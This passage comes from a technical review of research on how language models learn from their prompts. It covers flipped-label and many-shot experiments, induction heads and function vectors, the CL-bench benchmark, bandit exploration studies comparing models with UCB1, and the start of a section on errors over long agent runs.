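Min and colleagues damaged the examples in other ways to find out why they help. When they replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated collection, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the direct method, but by at most 2 under the channel method, where the model never has to produce a label. Even random words worked better than no labels. A prompt with wrong labels still shows the kind of text, the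 possible answers and the layout. That can be enough to identify the task, and the model then relies on what it learned about film reviews in training.

Random labels are a weak test, though. With two possible labels, they are right half the time, so they neither support nor contradict the usual rule, and a Bayesian predictor that initially gave that rule a high probability would continue to do so. Labels that are always wrong are a stronger test, which Min and colleagues ran on two of their smaller models. MetaICL, a 774-million-weight model with extra training on few-shot prompts, kept 92% of the benefit of examples on classification tasks and all of it on multiple-choice tasks. GPT-J, with six billion weights, kept 97% on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points on classification. Both models still did better than with no examples, which would be very surprising if they had learned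 the wrong rule.

The choice of tasks also limits the finding. The models had probably learned something about most of these tasks in training. An invented rule would not have appeared in training, so a model shown random labels for it could have done no better than chance.

### Flipped labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested much larger models with every label in the examples reversed, so that positive reviews were labelled negative and vice versa. They scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its usual score, while one that follows them scores below the 50% expected from random guessing.

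Small models' accuracy changed little. The largest version of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, fell from about 90% to 22.5% accuracy, so it gave the reversed answer more than three times out of four. Accuracy also fell more for larger models within PaLM, a family of Google models. Larger models have presumably learned the meaning of "positive" more firmly, yet they gave the reversed answer more often.

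In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", so the model had to learn what each label stood for from the examples. Larger models were again better at this. Instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) also improved this ability, but it strengthened the models' reliance on the usual meaning of labels even more, which made them less likely to follow examples with flipped labels.

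The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Min and colleagues tried always-wrong labels only on models with up to six billion weights, and Wei and colleagues found that small models mostly ignore such labels. Min and colleagues did test GPT-3 with random labels, but those don't consistently contradict the correct ones. So a large model can learn a pairing of inputs and labels from its prompt, but a test with random labels will usually fail to detect this.

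However, these models learned only small changes to a task they already knew, such as giving the opposite label or writing "foo" for negative. They still had to tell good reviews from bad ones, which they couldn't have learned from 16 labelled sentences.

### Hundreds of examples

Min and colleagues found that performance improved little beyond eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random. They suggested that a few examples are enough to show the format and the possible answers, whereas ordinary training keeps improving with more data because it has to learn which answer goes with which input. By that reasoning, a model that learns this pairing from its prompt should keep improving as examples are added.

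In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) put hundreds or thousands of examples in each prompt, which was possible because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of a million tokens. The model improved on a wide range of tasks, including translation into languages with little training text. With enough examples, it also learned to predict reversed labels, which it had failed to do with short prompts, and to classify lists of numbers, a task where the wording of the prompt does not indicate the answer. But on some tasks, including competition mathematics, performance declined after a certain number of examples, and Agarwal and colleagues could not fully explain why.

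Human-written solutions are expensive at this scale, so the researchers also had the model write its own. They used the solutions that reached the known correct answer as examples, which worked well on reasoning problems. Like the steps in an agent's history, these examples were the model's own work, but the researchers had already removed the failed attempts.

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, Adrian de Wynter (2025) argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense but generalises poorly. He tested models on formal problems, where a program can generate as many new cases as needed, and controlled for memorised answers and prompt wording. With many examples, the choice of model and the phrasing of the request mattered less. Accuracy still fell when the test cases came from a different distribution than the examples, and it varied widely between formally similar problems.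 A model that had learned the rule should have done well in both situations. De Wynter concludes that models infer patterns from regularities in the prompt, some of which have nothing to do with the rule.

### Induction heads

Experiments on labels measure only a model's inputs and outputs, but other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that produce in-context learning. The best understood of these parts is the induction head. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which makes its own comparisons between tokens, and an induction head is one that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B.

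This takes two layers. Suppose that the text so far is

```
A B C A B A D A
```

1. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and adds a copy of that token to the position's internal numbers. The first B now carries the information "I am B, and A came before me". The D carries "I am D, and A came before me".
2. In the second layer, the head at the final A looks for positions whose previous token was A. Its query encodes A, and the keys encode the copies from the first step, so it matches the two Bs and the D.
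3. The head reads out the tokens at those positions and adds them to the prediction. With equal attention to all three, it gives B a probability of two thirds and D one third.

This behavior does not depend on what the tokens mean. The same weights continue an invented surname or a string of random digits, so this is a clear case of a model getting new information from its prompt.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) shows when a network develops this mechanism and when it develops a different one. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. A Markov chain generated each sequence, using a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The researchers drew a fixed number of chains, $K$, before training, and the network had to predict the next symbol without being told which chain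 had generated the sequence.

The network can solve this in two ways. It can count which symbols have followed the current one, as an induction head does. Or it can store all $K$ chains in its weights, work out which chain produced the sequence, and look up the answer. The second method needs less evidence but doesn't work for a chain that was not in training.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two chains, equally likely. In chain 1, B follows A 90% of the time and D follows A 10% of the time. Chain 2 swaps these percentages and is otherwise the same. The sequence above has two Bs and one D after A, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of chain 1, and the probability that B comes next is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is a better estimate than the induction head's 0.67 if the sequence came from one of the two chains. If it came from a new chain in which B and D are equally likely,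 a network with only the two stored chains would swing towards one or the other however long the sequence became, while the induction head's estimate would settle at 0.5.

When trained on few chains, the networks learned to identify the chain. Above a threshold number of training chains, they abruptly formed an induction head and could handle chains they had never seen. Just above the threshold, the induction head formed first, but with further training the networks switched to using stored chains. Gibson and colleagues traced each method by replacing the signal on each connection inside the network with its average, one connection at a time, and measuring how much the prediction changed. Identification used a different circuit from induction. The early layers condensed the whole sequence into a representation of the chain, which changed how the later layers responded to the current symbol.

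This bears on the dispute over labels, because recognising a task and learning one can involve separate circuits, and the same network design can develop either, depending on how varied its training data are. Language models are trained on both common tasks and a wide variety of rare ones, so one would expect them to have both circuits. However, this extrapolates from results in a two-layer network with ten symbols.

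### Function vectors

Copying by induction heads can't explain how a language model answers even the simplest few-shot prompts. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model answers "slow", which isn't in the prompt. Copying can supply at most the format, so the model must also represent the idea of an opposite.

Two groups found such a representation in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran a model on a prompt with examples and recorded its internal numbers at the last arrow, in a middle layer. They then ran the model on a new word without examples and inserted the recorded numbers at the same place. They took the recording from a prompt that ended in a different word, so that it wouldn't contain the answer. The model performed the task on the new word with 80 to 90% of the accuracy it had with examples in the prompt.

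Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the signal to particular attention heads. They scrambled the answers in the examples so that the model failed, then replaced one head's output at a time with its output from an unscrambled prompt to see which heads restored the right answer. A small number of heads accounted for most of the recovery. A function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs over many prompts for the same task. Adding the vector for opposites to a run on ordinary text, with no examples and no arrows, can make the model produce an opposite at that point. The fixed weight patches that Mazzawi and colleagues computed have a similar use, since they too replace an instruction that acts the same way on every input.

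Researchers had credited induction heads with much of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this explanation against function vectors by ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring how much its performance drops. In 12 language models, Yin and Steinhardt disabled either the heads that scored highest as induction heads or those that contributed most to function vectors. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, and more so in the larger models. Disabling only the induction heads that were not also function-vector heads reduced accuracy little.

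Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed later, so they speculate that copying is a step on the way to the more abstract mechanism. The earlier evidence for induction heads often relied on a different measure, namely how much better a model predicts words late in a text than words near its start. Copying repeated names and phrases helps a great deal with that but not with "fast → slow", so both findings can be right about what they measured.

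Function vectors fit the view that examples select a task the model already knows. A vector for "opposite" is useful only because the later layers can already find opposites. But most tasks in these studies need a one-word answer, while an agent's transcript contains long stretches of repeated commands and file names, the kind of text that induction heads copy. Separate experiments examine how models attend to their own past responses.

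### Reading a fact and training on it

A developer who wants a model to use new information can put it in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*. They wrote data sets about invented things with nonsense names, so that nothing from earlier training could help. Models were then tested on statements that followed from the data but did not appear in it. For example, a model might be given the fact that femps are more dangerous than glons, then tested on whether glons are less dangerous than femps. Other tests required a short chain of deduction.

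Models generally drew these inferences better when the information was in the prompt than when they had been fine-tuned on the same information. The gap is clearest for reversals. A model trained on a statement in one direction often fails on the other direction, but handles it easily when the statement is in the prompt. A likely reason is that fine-tuning on "femps are more dangerous than glons" mostly adjusts the weights to produce "glons" after the rest of that sentence, whereas a model answering a question about glons can attend to any sentence in the prompt that mentions them. However, fine-tuned models did manage some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

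Lampinen and colleagues also combined in-context learning with fine-tuning. They had a model read the facts in its prompt and write out what followed from them, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data, which improved the fine-tuned model's test results. Information in a prompt thus isn't a weaker substitute for training, at least while it fits in the context window.

### New rules from a supplied text

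These facts were a sentence long, but workplace documents contain dozens of rules that interact. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models learn from texts like that. Experts wrote 500 texts, with 1,899 tasks. Some texts are wholly fictional, such as the legal system of an invented country or a new programming language. Others alter real material or draw on obscure and recent sources. The texts and instructions average 10,400 tokens and reach 65,000. They contain all the information needed, so the model doesn't have to search for anything.

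This design deals with the problem that made the label experiments hard to interpret, which is that a model may recognise a task it learned in training. When Dou and colleagues removed the text and left only the question, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Almost none of a model's score can therefore come from recognising a familiar task, though the skills it applies to the text, such as arithmetic or legal reasoning, still come from training.

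Ten models in reasoning mode solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of them solved, overall and in each of the four categories.

| Model | Overall | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
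| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

Developers have since replaced these 2025 models, so the scores are a baseline for newer systems and don't show where the limit is.

The scoring also probably makes the answers look worse than they were. Each task has a checklist of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements on average, and an answer counts only if it meets every one. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 17 items in only 24% of tasks. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true rate per requirement is likely to be lower than 92%, but a score of 23.7% doesn't mean that the model misunderstood three quarters of the texts. GPT-5.1 checked the answers and agreed with two other models, and with human reviewers on a sample of 100 answers,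 more than 90% of the time. That agreement is good, but differences of a point or two between models are still uncertain.

In one task, the model was given a manual for programming delivery drones. A user wanted drone D-998 to take hazardous cargo to Sector 4 in gusty wind, and told the model to skip the safety checks with a function that the manual doesn't contain. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but the safe plan it offered instead left out the manual's required request for airspace clearance and never specified the drone or the destination. The answer met two of the four requirements and counted as a failure.

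Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and an answer could have more than one type. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the text in 55% of its failures and misapplied something in 62%. Weaker models ignored something more often, in up to 66% of their failures, but every model misapplied something in at least 60%. Better models apparently notice more of what is in the text without getting much better at using it. More reasoning helped only a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%.

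*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) suggests that a reader could work out most of what the experts' checklists required. It traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the supplied text, 71.6% of them to an explicit statement, and found only 0.4% that a reader could not derive. It also reports that twelve existing methods for helping models with such material brought limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt.

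The last column of the table, discovery and simulation, is the most relevant to agents because the model often has to infer the rule from data, such as measurements of electrons spiralling in a magnetic field. In the other three categories, the text states the rules and the model has to apply them. The average fell to about 12% in discovery and simulation, though results varied a lot within the category. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data but only 16.8% of those with observational records. An agent's history is closer to observational records than to a manual, since nobody has written down what follows from it. The same team has also built a test on messier material, with 405 tasks based on everyday messages, fragmented notes and activity logs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes this test in *CL-bench Life*.

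### Evidence that the model did not gather

About half of the tasks in CL-bench come in sequences, where later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. Dou and colleagues designed these later tasks around the standard solution, so, unlike in an agent's loop, a wrong answer to one task does not become the premise of the next.

In the label experiments too, the model's answers don't affect what it reads next. Agarwal and colleagues came closest to an agent's situation by using solutions the model had written itself, but they needed the correct answers in advance to remove the bad solutions.

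In the two-button bandit, an experimenter could give a model a record of 50 presses of each button, in which one button gave 30 coins and the other gave 20, and ask which to press. This tests whether the model can compare two totals, but not whether it would have tried both buttons often enough to produce such a record itself.

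## Experiments with repeated choices and rewards

In a bandit experiment, the model starts with an empty history and fills it with its own choices and their rewards. Each option's average payoff stays the same, so any change in the model's choices comes from its history or from chance. The experimenter knows which option is best and can run a standard algorithm on the same problem to see how much a competent agent would lose through bad luck alone.

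### Greedy lock-in and the UCB1 bonus

When one button pays a coin 60% of the time and the other pays 40% of the time, a greedy agent (one that always presses the button with the higher success rate so far) gets stuck on the worse button in 16% of runs. This happens when it tries each button once and only the worse one pays.

The agent can also get stuck on the worse button more slowly. In another 24% of runs (0.4 × 0.6), both buttons fail on the first try. The agent then picks at random until one succeeds, and stays with that one for good because the other's observed success rate is still zero. The worse button succeeds first in 40% of these runs, which raises the total share of runs stuck on it to 25.6%.

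UCB1, an algorithm that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, avoids this by adding a bonus for options the agent knows little about. In each round the agent picks the option with the highest score

$$\hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the average reward from option $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of rounds so far. The bonus shrinks each time the agent tries the option and grows slowly while the agent neglects it.

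The table shows what UCB1 does after the unlucky start, in which the better button fails on its only trial. To make the case as hard as possible, we assume that the worse button then gives a reward every time.

| Rounds so far | Score of the better button | Score of the worse button |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 |
| 3 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 |
| 4 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | 1 + 0.96 = 1.96 |
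| 5 | 0 + 1.79 = 1.79 | 1 + 0.90 = 1.90 |
| 6 | 0 + 1.89 = 1.89 | 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 |

After six rounds the neglected button has the higher score, so UCB1 tries it again in round 7 at the latest. If the worse button had failed in one of those rounds, its score would have been lower and the switch might have come sooner. The bonus of a neglected option keeps growing, so UCB1 eventually retries any option that did badly through bad luck.

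Exploring also loses coins, though. If both buttons pay at exactly their average rates, UCB1 presses the worse one about 29 times in the first 100 rounds and about 130 times in the first 1,000, losing roughly 6 and 26 coins. The greedy agent loses about 5 and 50 coins on average through the lock-ins described above. So over 100 rounds, total reward hardly distinguishes an agent that explores from one that doesn't. Experiments with language models are often about that short, because every round needs another call to the model.

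### GPT-4 on a five-option bandit

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), looked at which options a model stopped trying. Their main task had five options and lasted 100 rounds per run. The best option gave a reward 60% of the time, and the other four did so 40% of the time. They counted "suffix failures", runs in which the model never picked the best option in the second half. Such a run is unlikely to recover, because the model gets no new evidence about an option it no longer tries.

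The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, all from 2023. They varied five features of the prompt, with two versions of each, for 32 combinations. They described the options as buttons or as advertisements, and either hinted at the need to explore or kept the wording neutral. They listed every past round or gave only the number of tries and the average reward for each option. They asked for a single choice or for probabilities, and either let the model reason in writing first or had it answer directly.

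The table shows some of the results for GPT-4, with 10 runs per prompt, and for two standard algorithms. The "best-looking" option is the one with the highest average reward so far. The reward column is scaled so that always picking the best option would give 1 on average and never picking it would give 0.

| Agent | Suffix failures | Rounds on the best-looking option | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
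| UCB algorithm | 2% | 76% | 0.55 |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt (full list of rounds) | 50% | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, summary of results | 60% | 99% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, full list, written reasoning | 50% | 78% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, full list, asked for probabilities | 0% | 45% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, summary, hint, written reasoning with a reminder | 0% | 69% | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than the UCB algorithm even though half of its runs abandoned the best option. Many of the other runs happened to settle on that option early, which gave them a high total reward over 100 rounds. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the basic prompt to 500 rounds, more than 60% of the runs picked the best option only a few times, and the average reward dropped well below UCB's.

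The middle column suggests that the failures had more than one cause. When GPT-4 was given a summary but no room to reason, it was almost perfectly greedy and failed about as often as the greedy algorithm. When it was given the full list of rounds, it picked the best-looking option only about half the time, so greed can't explain those failures. It may have been unable to compute five averages reliably from a long list, or may not have attempted to. When the prompt asked for probabilities, GPT-4 never stopped picking the best option altogether, but it spread its picks almost evenly to the end and so made little use of what it had learned.

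Only the prompt in the last row of the table avoided both failures. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested that prompt in 40 runs of 200 rounds each, along with a version that replaced the summary with the full list. Suffix failures occurred in one run with the summary (3%) and five without it (12%), and they concluded that an external summary is essential. That difference could easily be chance, and the version without the summary had the higher median reward. The stronger evidence is that none of the other prompts worked on any of the three models. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did worse still.

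### Unequal learning from good and bad outcomes

A model that averages its rewards correctly can still get stuck, as the greedy agent does, and it gets stuck more easily if it gives good outcomes more weight than bad ones. *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reports that a language model, tested on three learning tasks adapted from psychology, learned more from rewards that were better than expected than from rewards that were worse.

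Psychologists describe such learning with a running estimate $V$ of an option's value, which moves towards each new reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate V moves after each outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 0.3 when the reward is higher than expected and 0.1 when it is lower. For a button that gives a reward of 1 on 40% of presses and 0 otherwise, the estimate levels off where the average upward move, 0.4 × 0.3 × (1 − V), equals the average downward move, 0.6 × 0.1 × V, which is at V = 0.67. If this is the worse of two buttons, an agent that keeps pressing it would come to value it at 0.67, and would not switch even if it correctly valued the better button at 0.60.

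The asymmetry depended on how the task was framed. When the prompt also reported the reward the other option would have given, the model learned more from bad news than from good news about that option. This favours the model's earlier choice, as does learning more from good news about the chosen option. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt didn't present the choices as the model's own, which makes the finding relevant to agents, whose prompts consist largely of choices marked as theirs.

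This error concerns how much weight a model gives to the reward that followed its action. It differs from the one Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own guess as an expert's choice, but both make repetition more likely. However, Schubert and colleagues found similar patterns in small networks that they had trained to do well on tasks of this kind, which suggests that the asymmetry can be part of a good strategy.

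### What the options are called

UCB1 takes only numbers as input, so renaming the buttons would not change its behavior, but a language model also reads the names. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measures how much the names matter in a nearly minimal task. Three options always give rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and the agent has ten rounds. The model receives a summary of its results in a prompt based on the one that had worked for GPT-4.

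In one version, the names were random strings such as "f4tjo5". In another, they were "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward", which either matched the actual rewards or had the highest and lowest swapped. In a third, the model had to recommend clothes to a user in a given climate, and the item with the highest reward was either the one that suited the weather or the one that suited it least.

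The table gives regret as a fraction of the maximum possible regret. UCB1 scores 0.15 because it tries each option once and then stays with the best, so it loses 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500.

| Agent | Random strings | Rank words, correct | Rank words, swapped | Clothes, suited to the weather | Clothes, unsuited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
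| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the options had random names, Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, did about as well as UCB1. When the names contained correct rank words, it chose the best option from the start and lost nothing. When the rank words were swapped, it tried an average of only 1.7 of the three options, and its loss was 79% of the maximum possible.

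Trusting the names can be reasonable. A name is a kind of prior evidence, and people who write "highest reward" on a button usually mean it. An agent that trusts the name loses nothing if it is true and everything if it has been swapped, while an agent that tries all three options loses 0.15 in either case. Trusting the name therefore gives a higher expected reward if the name is more than 85% likely to be true. Over 1,000 rounds, trying all three would lose only 0.0015, so trust would be much harder to justify.

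Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, which changed the rewards to −25, −50 and −75 but kept the differences between the options the same. Yet with swapped rank words, regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.28 for OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The models usually tried something else after "Highest Reward" gave −75, but mostly did not after it gave 25, although nothing in the prompt indicated whether 25 was good. The models apparently compare a reward with the amounts that are usual in text, where a positive score tends to be acceptable.

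Prompts could reduce the effect. A warning that names may be misleading lowered Qwen's regret on swapped rank words from 0.79 to 0.47, and adding an instruction to explore lowered it to about 0.25. But the same additions raised its regret on correct rank words from zero to 0.07 and then 0.17. A developer deciding whether to use them therefore has to know whether misleading or correct names are more likely.

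Each figure is based on ten runs, so small differences mean little. Austin and colleagues also limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning but set no limit for Gemini, so Gemini's better results may come from the extra reasoning as much as from the model. Even without a limit, Gemini lost more than half of the possible reward when the clothes did not suit the weather.

### New candidates or repeat measurements

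An agent choosing among three fixed rewards has little left to decide once it has tried them all. A laboratory looking for a better protein has a harder problem, because it has too many candidates to test them all and its measurements contain errors. It can use each measurement to test a new candidate or to recheck one that looked good. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated this choice and tested five models on it, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

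Each candidate is one of 160,000 possible four-letter strings. In the main test, a mathematical rule assigns each candidate's value. The best is worth 8.76, and every run starts from one worth 6.87. The model orders four measurements in each of 15 rounds, then names the candidate it considers best. Only 7% of candidates work. If the model orders a measurement of one that doesn't, the program rejects the order and asks for a replacement. After three rejected replacements, the model loses that measurement. A successful measurement returns the true value with a random error of about 7.3%, or nearly 0.6 for a candidate worth 8, so a single lucky reading can easily make such a candidate look like the best one.

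Karim and Keon recorded the share of measurements that went to candidates the model had already chosen to measure. This share doesn't by itself show whether re-testing was a mistake, so they also split the shortfall of the final pick into two losses. Exploration loss is the gap between the best candidate that exists and the best one the model measured, and selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and its final pick. For comparison, they ran a scripted rule that re-tests its current best candidate once per round and uses the other three measurements on candidates one letter away from it.

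| Agent | Re-testing share | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

The three models made final picks of similar value, but for nearly opposite reasons. Opus used three quarters of its measurements on candidates it already had. It chose well among them but never measured the better ones. Gemini searched about as widely as the scripted rule but often named the wrong candidate. In 78% of its runs, it had measured the candidate it named only once. Opus gained 0.75 over the starting candidate, and the scripted rule gained 1.00.

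When Karim and Keon gave Opus a summary listing the number of readings and the average for each candidate, its re-testing share rose by four percentage points, which suggests that losing track of its results was not the reason it re-tested. A note on how the candidate values were built lowered the share by five points, and a list of ten untried candidates lowered it by 18 points. Even without measurement error, Opus and the two other models that re-tested most still spent at least half of their measurements on repeats. Karim and Keon conclude that these models run short of new candidates worth trying. That fits the rules of the task, because the program often rejects a new candidate but never rejects one that has already worked.

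So the summary that seemed to matter for GPT-4 made little difference here. This task requires the agent to come up with options, unlike a bandit, where the prompt names every option and the agent only has to decide when to try each one. An agent that can't think of a good alternative will repeat itself even if it has a good record of its past choices.

An important limitation is that Opus ran with reasoning switched off, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at their lowest reasoning setting. When Karim and Keon switched reasoning on for Opus, it still re-tested 69% of the time, but they report no such check for GPT-6.1 Sol. None of the models had tools, and the standard prompt mentioned neither measurement errors nor repeats. The scripted rule also had an advantage, because the researchers chose its number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best.

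The rule didn't always lead, either. On two data sets of real protein measurements, with the names of the amino acids scrambled, GPT-6.1 Sol's average pick was slightly better than the rule's. But it often named the same candidate in different runs, and once the analysis accounts for this, its lead could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the rule on both proteins. Opus did worse on one and was about level or slightly behind on the other, depending on the comparison.

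### Humans and models gathering evidence

A poor final choice can come from gathering poor evidence or from using good evidence badly, and total reward does not show which happened. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that distinguishes the two causes. Each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then tries to identify the 90% button. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds. The presses earn nothing, and only the final answer counts.

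Each button starts with a probability of 25%. If the player presses A and gets red, Bayes' rule raises its probability to

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.375$$

A second red would raise it to 0.52, and a green would cut it to 0.11. For these numbers, the best strategy is always to press the available button that is currently most likely to be the odd one. A player who does this and then names the most likely button wins 67.8% of games.

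Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a player would have won by drawing the best conclusion from the presses they made. The sampling loss is how far this figure falls below the optimum, and the inference loss is how far the player's actual success rate falls below this figure. The table compares 46 people, who played 100 games each, with the average of eight models that reasoned at length, and gives the losses in percentage points.

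| Players | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People gathered evidence almost perfectly but made mistakes in using it, while the models did the reverse. Extended reasoning cut the models' inference loss by 10.9 points but their sampling loss by only 3.0. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the one model for which the researchers give token counts, used more reasoning tokens on each button press than on its final answer, so the smaller drop in sampling loss doesn't seem to come from reasoning less about which button to press.

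The best strategy here is to keep testing the most likely button, so the sampling loss is not a failure to explore in the usual sense. The models departed from this strategy too often, particularly when their first choice was unavailable and they had to use the next most likely button. Guiomar and colleagues tested only one version of the task, and with a different number of buttons or different odds, the best strategy could be to spread the presses more widely. People also played on a screen that blocked unavailable buttons, whereas the models could name them by mistake, but leaving out the games where that happened did not remove the difference between the two effects of reasoning. The models were mostly from 2025. The best at sampling, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a loss of 2.8 points, not significantly different from the human figure.

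### Stronger models and richer tasks

Whether strong models still explore badly depends on the task. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite met the most basic requirement by trying all three randomly named options in every run. But the rewards had no noise, so one try was enough to learn what an option paid. None of these newer studies repeats the five-option, 100-round bandit on a leading model with full reasoning, so they can't show whether the failure Krishnamurthy and colleagues found in GPT-4 has disappeared.

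The newer results also point to several different biases rather than a single one that better models might outgrow. GPT-4 gave up on good options too early, Opus 4.7 re-tested too much, Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little, and the models in the button game did not concentrate enough on the leading suspect. In all these cases, reasoning helped less than one might expect with choosing what to try next. Schmied and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make otherwise greedy models explore more, but fine-tuning changes the weights.

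An agent with a code tool could avoid some of these failures by computing the averages or running UCB1. The experiments excluded code tools to measure what the model does unaided, so the scores probably understate what an agent with such a tool could do on a bandit.

Code of this kind is less useful when the right choice depends on text. In one common test, an agent sorts bank customers' complaints into 77 categories and is told only whether each answer was correct. The right category depends on the complaint, so a short table of each category's average reward, like the one GPT-4 received, would be almost useless. The agent has to generalise from one complaint to similar ones.

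Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, compared two ways of handling such tasks. In the first, a language model (Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5) reads the history and either chooses an option or predicts rewards. In the second, a program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an ordinary bandit algorithm learns from those numbers. The second method generally matched or beat the first at a fraction of the cost.

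The first method still did best on some invented film-recommendation tasks where the reward depended on the meaning of the text. Berdica and colleagues' version prompts the model several times to predict each option's reward, then picks the option with the highest average prediction plus a bonus for the spread of the predictions. This resembles UCB1, except that the bonus depends on how much the model's predictions vary rather than how often it has tried the option. If the model made the same wrong prediction for an option every time, that option would get no bonus, even if the model had never tried it.

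Bandit experiments also leave out the lasting consequences of a choice. An agent that deletes a file to see what happens can't try the alternative afterwards. Real tasks also don't usually give a numerical reward for each action. When a test fails at step 60, the cause may be an edit at step 12, and the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions caused the failure.

Real tasks are easier in other respects. Random names prevent a language model from using the general knowledge that makes it useful, and swapped names make that knowledge misleading. In most software projects, a folder called "tests" contains tests, and an agent that opens it first will usually find what it needs sooner than an algorithm that has to try every folder once.

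## Experiments that alter the record of past errors and actions

In bandit experiments and ordinary agent runs, errors and repeated actions build up as the history gets longer, so the effects of length, errors and repetition are hard to tell apart. Researchers who write or edit the history themselves can vary one of these at a time while keeping the task and the next step the same. Any change in the model's accuracy on that step must then come from the history rather than from the difficulty of the task.

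### How long a run would last at constant accuracy

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model whose errors have no effect on one another. It gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, so it completes $H$ steps without an error with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

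$$p^{H} = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the horizon at 50% success tenfold, from 69 steps to 693, though a test of single steps would barely detect the improvement.

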